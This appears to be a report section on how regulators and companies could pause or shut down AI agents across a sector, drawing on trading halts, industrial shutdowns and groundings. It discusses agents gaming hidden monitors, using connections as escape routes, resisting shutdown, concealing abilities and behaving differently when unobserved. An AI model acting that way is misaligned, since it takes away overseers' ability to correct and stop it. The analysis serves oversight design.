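OpenAI could interrupt its tests in July 2026 because it controlled the models, the machines they ran on and the agents' credentials. A sector-wide pause would have to stop agents that belong to many companies and use models from several developers. Researchers have outlined how such a pause might work, and lawmakers have started to decide who could order it.

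### A tiered circuit breaker for AI agents

The proposal closest to a trading halt comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers, among many other safeguards, for a marketplace where AI agents delegate tasks to one another and trade services. The researchers worry that a large group of agents could gain abilities, or cause harm, that tests of single agents would not reveal.

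The breaker would monitor how often agents interact, because a sudden jump could be the start of a feedback spiral. It would also monitor whether one group of agents is taking an abnormal share of resources and how quickly agents are making new tools.

The response would come in tiers. In the lowest tier, the marketplace would raise the cost of each transaction or impose a rate limit, which caps how many requests an agent can make in a given time. These measures could apply only to the fastest agents or to one part of the market. The highest tier would pause all non-essential agents. Full operation would resume once the anomaly had been diagnosed and, if necessary, fixed.

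Suppose hospitals' purchasing agents normally send suppliers' agents 1,000 messages a minute. At 3,000, the marketplace might charge a cent per message. At 10,000, it might limit each agent to ten messages a minute, and at 50,000 it might stop every agent except those ordering urgent medicines. Tomašev and colleagues name these measures but don't set thresholds, so the numbers here are invented. Stock exchanges, by contrast, could consult decades of past prices when they set theirs.

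Slowing agents down can help even if nobody stops them. Suppose every message prompts two more. If agents reply within a second, they will be sending more than a million messages a second after 20 seconds. If the marketplace holds each message for a minute, the same growth takes 20 minutes, which gives staff time to notice it. But a mandatory delay does not stop the growth, and it also holds up urgent messages, such as a hospital's request for blood.

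Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents so that they cannot game it. Agents might still infer a limit by noticing when the marketplace slows them down.

The design also depends on controlling the marketplace. Each agent would need an identity tied to its legal owner, and the marketplace would monitor every connection to the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are useful only if they can affect that world, but that each connection allowing this is also a possible escape route.

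The proposal is for a future network of agents, and it describes such breakers as something researchers were only starting to explore. The closest experiment is probably Wang and Saxena's order freeze, which worked in a simulated market for one stock, with agents that had no information about the freeze.

### Agents from different companies

Who can stop a group of AI agents depends on who governs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop them all. When several organisations' agents interact under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace, each organisation controls only its own agents and relies on the rules to govern the others. The open internet has no central authority, and failures can appear across the whole population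 of agents.

A company that watches only its own agents could easily miss a failure that spans many companies. Suppose 300 pharmacies use purchasing agents that read the same mistaken warning of a shortage, and each agent doubles its order for an antibiotic. Each pharmacy sees one large order, which might be reasonable. Only someone who adds up all the orders can see that the agents are about to cause a real shortage. A stock exchange can do this easily because the orders pass through its computers. A health regulator would first have to make pharmacies or wholesalers report their orders quickly and in a common format.

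### Where a stop could act

Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent, from the model to the power supply. The table merges two of them and adds payments and market access.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | New output from that model | Instructions already issued; agents that switch models |
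| Server running the agent's program | Deploying firm or cloud company | That copy of the agent | Copies started elsewhere |
| Credentials and tools | Deploying firm or the service it uses | Actions through that account or tool | Attempts through other accounts or tools |
| Payments | Banks and card networks | Purchases | Messages, changes to records and other free actions |
| Market access | Exchange, broker or online marketplace | Dealings in that market | Activity everywhere else |
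| Computer chips | Chip maker or regulator, if the chips had such controls | Models running on those chips | Models running on other chips |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Everything on those machines | Effects on other systems |

These stops do not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a payment or changing a patient's record. Cutting the power may also destroy logs that investigators need.

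A firm that deploys an AI agent usually knows best what the agent is for, and can stop it without affecting anyone else. But if 400 hospitals use agents, every hospital has to act to pause them all. A model provider could stop the agents at every hospital that uses its model, but if it can't tell which accounts belong to hospitals, it has to cut off all its other customers too.

A website or online marketplace may struggle to shut agents out. Perez recounts that eBay tried to block an automated program by its internet addresses, failed, and needed a court order. LinkedIn's dispute with a company that collected data from its pages lasted more than five years before a permanent injunction ended it, which would be much too slow in an emergency.

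Requiring agents to identify themselves would help. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop ways to track agents, verify who built and operates them, and revoke their access.

Perez describes proposals for chips that work only while their manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing permission. A regulator could then stop an AI system by letting that permission lapse, but someone would still have to decide when to do so and on what evidence.

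Stopping one agent may require several companies to act, and Perez found no law that obliges companies sharing a deployment to help one another do so. They might still cooperate voluntarily, as antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers did to contain the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. But one participant said that group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

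### Downloaded models

A model provider can stop a model only while the provider is running it. Many companies instead download a model's weights and run the model on their own or rented machines. The developer can stop offering new downloads, but existing copies keep working.

Suppose 1,000 firms in a sector use equally active agents, 700 of them on models that providers host and 300 on downloaded ones. If every provider stops its models, the pause covers 70% of agent activity. But if 100 of the 700 firms keep a downloaded model as a backup and switch to it, coverage falls to 60%. Firms could automate this switch as a sensible precaution against ordinary outages. The pause would then push activity towards models that providers cannot stop, much as a halt in one market can push traders into another.

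A regulator could still order these firms, or the cloud companies whose machines they rent, to stop the agents. It would first have to find the firms and then issue many more orders than it would need to stop a few providers.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to shut off two models for all users. Perez gives a detailed account. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, except that screening programs diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

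On 12 June the Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The company had no way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

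Anthropic then trained a new screening program that blocked the demonstrated method. The government loosened its restrictions in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. But the government never published the directive or disclosed a specific security finding, so outsiders can't easily judge which side was right.

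The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly. It also shows that a stop can affect more users than intended when the provider lacks one fact about them. A health regulator could face the same problem if it ordered a provider to stop only the agents working in hospitals.

The order was much narrower than a sector pause, since it covered only two models from one company. If Anthropic was right that other models had comparable abilities, anyone seeking those abilities could have used a competitor's model. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but it did so under a voluntary agreement and under protest.

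### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined more ordinary cases, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules fixed in advance. Perez excluded those in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of the 1,213 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off access in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system worked in only 32.

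In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez identified either a legal gap, meaning the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use, or a technical gap, meaning someone would first have had to build the technology.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Share legal |
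|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The risk-scoring program COMPAS is an example of a legal gap. American courts kept using it in bail and sentencing decisions after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution suspended it. A security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall in 2016 is an example of a technical gap, because it could not detect the danger in time.

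The gap was also technical in 30 of the 35 such incidents involving AI that acted over many steps with little supervision. Most of these incidents involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about agents that handle payments or trade shares.

The 80% figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. It includes harms that were over almost at once, such as a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, and Perez did not count withdrawing a system afterwards as a stop. The database is also unlikely to include stops that quietly prevented harm.

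The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. The two AI systems agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible. Perez's rules also counted deepfakes spread through online platforms as legal gaps, although they are also technically difficult to screen out reliably. The contrast between physical and economic harm is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages depend on these choices.

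The incidents mostly involve single systems, so they can't show how well a sector pause would work. One that does resemble a sector pause occurred in 2019, when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX under its authority after two crashes, acting on preliminary evidence. The agency already had the legal power, and airlines knew exactly which aircraft to ground.

### Stop powers in Europe and Korea

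Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven include binding requirements to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI content. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and one of Korea's apply to an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by ordering a provider to suspend a chatbot.

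The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers interrupt the systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but no public authority has the power to use this control itself. A firm that uses such a system must suspend it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Authorities can instead restrict a product's availability. National regulators can require a company to fix, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a faulty product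 better than a failure that spreads through a sector in an hour.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to an emergency brake. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. However, the science ministry can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that receives an order might not have one to activate.

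The Korean power also does not cover purely financial harm. If payment agents drained customers' accounts, an agency would have to argue that people's lives or health were in danger to use it. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order companies to stop violating their safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work.

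Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can require them to do so when necessary.

### American law and the AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets an official stop a running AI system. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law lets the officials who receive these reports halt the model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

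The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a federal power over large AI companies. It would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include:

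- interference by an AI system with a lawful order to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by an AI system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

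The bill would settle much of what was unclear in the Anthropic episode, including who can give the order and how a company can challenge it. But it would create a kill switch for individual companies, not a sector pause. The Secretary could send orders to several companies, though the text appears to require a covered incident involving each one. If hundreds of agents caused a market crash while each followed its instructions, it might be hard to show that any one company's system had met the definition of a covered incident.

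The bill's coverage is also narrow. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. The Secretary could revise these definitions by rule. As written, they would leave out a bank that downloaded a model and used it only internally.

The bill also exempts structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test with an unreleased model. The Secretary might therefore have had no power to intervene in the incident that made the bill prominent.

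In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress in January.

The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act has also stalled. In September, Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language *Request for Senate Vote on AI "Emergency Shutdown Button" Bill Blocked* (2026).

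Bill Gates raised a different objection, telling NBC that AI systems could not yet take over computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead, as Giella reports. The July incident partly supports him, because OpenAI could shut its models down once it knew what they had done. But OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Better monitoring might have revealed the source sooner, though someone would still have needed the ability and the authority to stop the agents.

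### Automatic triggers and human orders

If an official must first consult two colleagues and establish that an incident has occurred, they cannot stop a spiral that moves as fast as the 2010 crash did. An automatic rate limit could act within seconds, even at night, and companies would know the rule in advance.

When a malfunction is slow, as when a hospital agent recommends slightly excessive doses, doctors who examine a few patients' records may recognise the problem long before any threshold trips. A health regulator could then act in time, with an order that stops only the faulty agent instead of every agent in the sector.

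Human orders to pause AI have weaknesses apart from slowness. Officials may act for political reasons, or wait too long because they fear blame for a needless shutdown. They also depend on companies for evidence. Under the EU's law, a firm decides whether its system is risky enough to suspend, relying largely on the provider's instructions. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement, one in Korea and one in Vietnam.

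The companies may also have trouble judging the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems could eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be good at obscuring evidence. An automatic trigger has the same weakness if it uses data the agents produce.

Automatic triggers and official decisions could work together, as the tiers in Tomašev and colleagues' proposal suggest. A payment network might automatically slow all AI agents for ten minutes when their transactions surge, while only an official could extend the slowdown or widen it to other networks. Small automatic steps could then have sensitive triggers, because a mistake would do less harm, and someone would still have to take responsibility for the broadest measures.

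Perez recommends that emergency orders identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short time unless officials show that the orders are still necessary. Perez also wants a common plan that binds, in advance, every company needed to carry out a stop. Otherwise officials would spend the first hours of an emergency finding out who controls the agents.

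## The cost of stopping and the conditions for restarting

A stock market can usually stop for 15 minutes without much harm, so exchanges can safely let a computer decide when to stop it. A hospital or a chemical plant often can't stop so easily, and restarting one may require proof that someone has fixed the fault.

### Why a short trading halt is cheap

An investor who owns 100 shares when trading stops still owns 100 shares when it restarts, and the companies keep operating in the meantime. The investor loses only the chance to trade, and most long-term investors had no plans to trade during a 15-minute halt.

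Everyone also knows when the halt should end, so a fund that needs cash by the end of the day can wait. If the halt had no set end, the fund might have to borrow money or sell something else immediately.

The cost rises as a halt gets longer, as it did during Hong Kong's four-day closure in 1987.

### A reopening auction, step by step

Suppose LULD pauses trading in a stock at $47.50. Its main exchange stops matching orders but still accepts them. Sellers offer 600 shares at any price, 200 at $46 or more, and 300 at $46.50 or more. Buyers want 300 shares at up to $47 and another 300 at up to $40.

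The exchange's computer calculates the price at which the most shares would trade. With these orders, that price is $40, at which buyers would take 600 shares and sellers would supply 600. The exchange publishes this expected price and updates it as orders arrive.

Two funds see the figure and think $40 is far too low. One offers to buy 400 shares at up to $46.50 and the other 500 at up to $46. The table shows the orders with theirs added.

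| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $47.00 | 300 | 1,100 | 300 |
| $46.50 | 700 | 1,100 | 700 |
| $46.00 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| $40.00 | 1,500 | 600 | 600 |

After five minutes the exchange sets the price at $46, and 800 shares change hands. The buyers who offered $47 and $46.50 get all the shares they wanted and pay $46. The fund that offered $46 gets 100 of its 500 shares. Normal trading then resumes, with the fund still bidding $46 for the other 400 shares and sellers offering 300 at $46.50.

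The two funds raised the price by $6. If they had been slower, the share would have reopened at $40.

### The failed reopenings of 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after falls in Asia. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous close, according to an SEC staff research note from that December, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

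LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. The 327 products therefore averaged more than three pauses each, and at least 731 of the pauses came after a product had already paused and reopened.

Many of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth, but nearly half of the securities the funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened.

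Suppose a fund was worth $100 at the previous close, and half of its holdings have opened 8% lower while the other half have not opened. If the unopened half are unchanged, the fund is worth $96. If they have fallen 20%, it is worth $86. A cautious trader who can't tell which is true might offer less than $86. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, as saying that some products appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

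Missing prices can't fully explain the volatility. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time.

Reopening at the wrong price could also lead to another pause. If a fund worth $90 reopened at $75 with a 10% price band, it could rise only to $82.50, the top of the band. Trading might then pause for another five minutes with the price still well below $90.

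The ICI, the investment fund industry's trade association, argued that exchanges' differing rules for reopening may have added to the volatility. At the time, other exchanges could resume trading in a share if its main exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that the SEC staff's note made no policy recommendations. A 2017 rule change, however, made the other exchanges wait for the main one.

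Exchanges also adopted common limits on the reopening price. In the earlier example, the first auction could not set a price more than 5% below $47.50. If the two funds had stayed away, the exchange would have extended the pause by five minutes and widened the limit by another 5%. The share could have reopened at $40 only after three extensions, which would have given the funds another 15 minutes to arrive.

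### Safe states and sequenced shutdown

A chemical reactor may contain hot, pressurised material in the middle of a reaction. If someone simply cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control or the reactor may release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. They might stop the supply of raw materials first, then cool the reactor, and switch off the pumps last. They aim to reach a safe state, in which the plant can stay without harming anyone.

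Industrial plants have several layers of protection. If operators don't respond to an alarm, automatic sensors and valves can shut the process down, and relief valves and physical barriers can limit the damage if the shutdown fails. Engineers commonly design the automatic layer so that a loss of power moves the plant towards its safe state.

These layers can still fail. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff mistook high-pressure alarms for a familiar problem, and a gas release killed four workers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers.

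A stopped train endangers the train behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the track. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as another sign of danger.

Stopping a train immediately is not always safest for passengers. If someone uses the alarm between stations on a current British train, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

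A system put into a safe state also has to stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, using air brakes and too few hand brakes. Firefighters later put out an engine fire and, following the railway's instructions, left the locomotive switched off. Without the engine, the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

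The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state. Stopping the AI is sometimes not enough to restore safety. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity away from a country's desalination plants. Switching off the agent would not bring the plants back immediately, so people would need another source of drinking water for several days.

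### A hospital group loses its agents

Suppose ten hospitals use AI agents to watch for patients who are getting worse, check drug doses, assign beds, order supplies and bill insurers. A regulator finds a dosing fault and pauses every hospital agent in the country. The table shows a plausible order of events.

| When problems begin | What fails | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | Warnings about patients who are getting worse | Bedside monitors with their own alarms, and nurses' rounds |
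| Within an hour | Dose checks on new prescriptions | Pharmacists' checks, starting with the most dangerous drugs |
| By evening | Bed assignments and transfers | Emergency admissions, using phones and a written bed list |
| Within days | Orders for medicines and blood | Deliveries under standing orders |
| Within weeks | Insurance claims | Wages and payments to suppliers, from cash reserves |

If the agents checked 6,000 prescriptions a day and a pharmacist needs three minutes for each, checking them all would take 300 hours of work a day, or 40 pharmacists on seven-and-a-half-hour shifts. Checking only the 1,000 riskiest would take about seven pharmacists, whom the hospitals could probably find. But someone must already have decided which drugs are riskiest, and the pharmacists must be able to open the records without an agent.

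The order of the shutdown matters too. If an agent adjusts patients' drug pumps, nurses need to take over the pumps before anyone revokes its access. The billing agents pose no immediate danger, so staff could stop them later.

If only one hospital lost its AI agents, it could send patients to a neighbour, but in a sector-wide pause the neighbour would have lost its agents too. A backup agent from another company would not help, because the pause would also cover it. The fallback therefore has to work without AI, and staff need to practise using it. The MWCB Working Group reported that the stock market's central data processors run tests of trading halts four times a year and that every exchange must join at least two.

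### Waymo's second freeway pause

The robotaxi company Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides in November 2026 after the incidents Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

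On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Waymo's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted the company's permit. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, and the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Waymo could keep the stop this narrow because the problem was limited to one type of road and the company controlled all the cars. Passengers could take a slower route or use another taxi.

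This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. The company had stopped freeway rides in May after several cars drove into construction zones, and was restarting them by 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). The first pause lasted at least eight weeks, far longer than any US trading halt described in this report, yet the cars entered another construction zone about three months after the restart. The DMV concluded that Waymo's earlier corrections had not fixed the problem.

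To resume, Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable for its decision. The pause was still in force on 20 November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported on it.

The pause could itself lead to more injuries by moving passengers to human-driven cars. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but this is the company's own figure and covers all its driverless miles, not just those on freeways. A car with a good average record can also still be dangerous near roadworks.

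Local emergency officials in California also have a power that resembles a small sector pause. They can temporarily close an area to driverless cars, according to Sierra Daily News. No more driverless cars may enter, and those already inside must leave. This is safer than making every car stop where it is, since a stopped car could block a fire engine.

### What a restart rule would need

Exchanges can reopen without finding out why prices fell, but aviation regulators usually require a repair before aircraft fly again. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, until November 2020, and lifted the ban once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before returning to service. After battery failures grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013, airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system. Perez notes that neither grounding order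 set an end date or required accident investigators to finish their work.

An AI restart rule could similarly require a diagnosis good enough to guide a repair, even if some questions remained open. If the hospitals could not find the cause of the dosing fault, they could restart the agent with less authority, for example by requiring a pharmacist to approve every recommendation.

They would also need evidence that the repair worked, beyond tests the agent can recognise and records it writes itself. Staff could have the agent recommend doses for current patients without acting on them, then compare its recommendations with pharmacists' decisions. If 3,000 independent cases produced no errors, the hospitals could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000, because an agent with that error rate would make no errors in 3,000 cases only about 5% of the time.

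This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In case it doesn't, the hospitals should keep limits that the agent can't change, such as a maximum dose set in the pump.

The agent could return to one hospital first, then three, then all ten, much as Anthropic restored access to its models in stages. Each stage would have to last long enough for harm to appear, and harm from excessive doses could take several days.

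Restarting in stages also prevents a surge. If purchasing agents at 400 hospitals restart together after three days, suppliers could receive four days' orders at once. A reopening auction can match a backlog of share orders in a moment, but suppliers need time to find and deliver medicines.

Finally, someone needs the authority to approve the restart. A company losing money during the halt may want to restart too early, while an official who fears blame for another failure may wait too long. An automatic restart after a fixed period would prevent endless delay but could release a system that was still faulty. The rules could instead give a regulator ten days to answer each restart request and require it to name the missing evidence if it refuses. None of the binding AI rules that Perez found fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

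### False alarms and the right threshold

How sensitive a trigger should be depends partly on the losses a needless stop would cause. A stop is worthwhile when p × M is greater than C, where p is the probability that the alarm is real, M is the harm a stop would prevent, and C is the losses from stopping.

Suppose a missed malfunction at the hospitals would cost $20 million and a stop would cost $2 million. The regulator should stop the agents if there is more than a 10% chance that the alarm is real. If better fallbacks reduce the cost of a stop to $100,000, any chance above 0.5% is enough to justify one.

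The next table applies the same costs to three possible thresholds, with invented error rates. It leaves out the cost of necessary stops.

| Threshold | Needless stops a year | Missed malfunctions a year | Annual cost at $2 million a stop | Annual cost at $100,000 a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 0.1 | $26 million | $3.2 million |
| Medium | 3 | 0.3 | $12 million | $6.3 million |
| High | 1 | 0.8 | $18 million | $16.1 million |

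The medium threshold is best when stops do a lot of harm, but the low one is best when they do little, even though it causes a needless stop every month. Spending money on fallbacks makes each stop less harmful, which lets the regulator act on weaker evidence.

Even exchanges, which can stop trading with little harm, avoid very sensitive triggers. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first market-wide threshold from 7% to 5%, but rejected the idea because earlier thresholds had been too low. Hospitals would have more reason to avoid sensitive triggers, because they could not tolerate false alarms as frequent as those in Wang and Saxena's simulation if each one halted the agents that watch patients.

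Pausing a whole sector can also penalise companies that have done nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, criticising the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect.

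Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to research Perez cites. Other causes may have contributed, but some of the damage outlasted the drilling pause. A regulator that counted only the working days lost during a pause would underestimate its cost and set the threshold for pausing too low.
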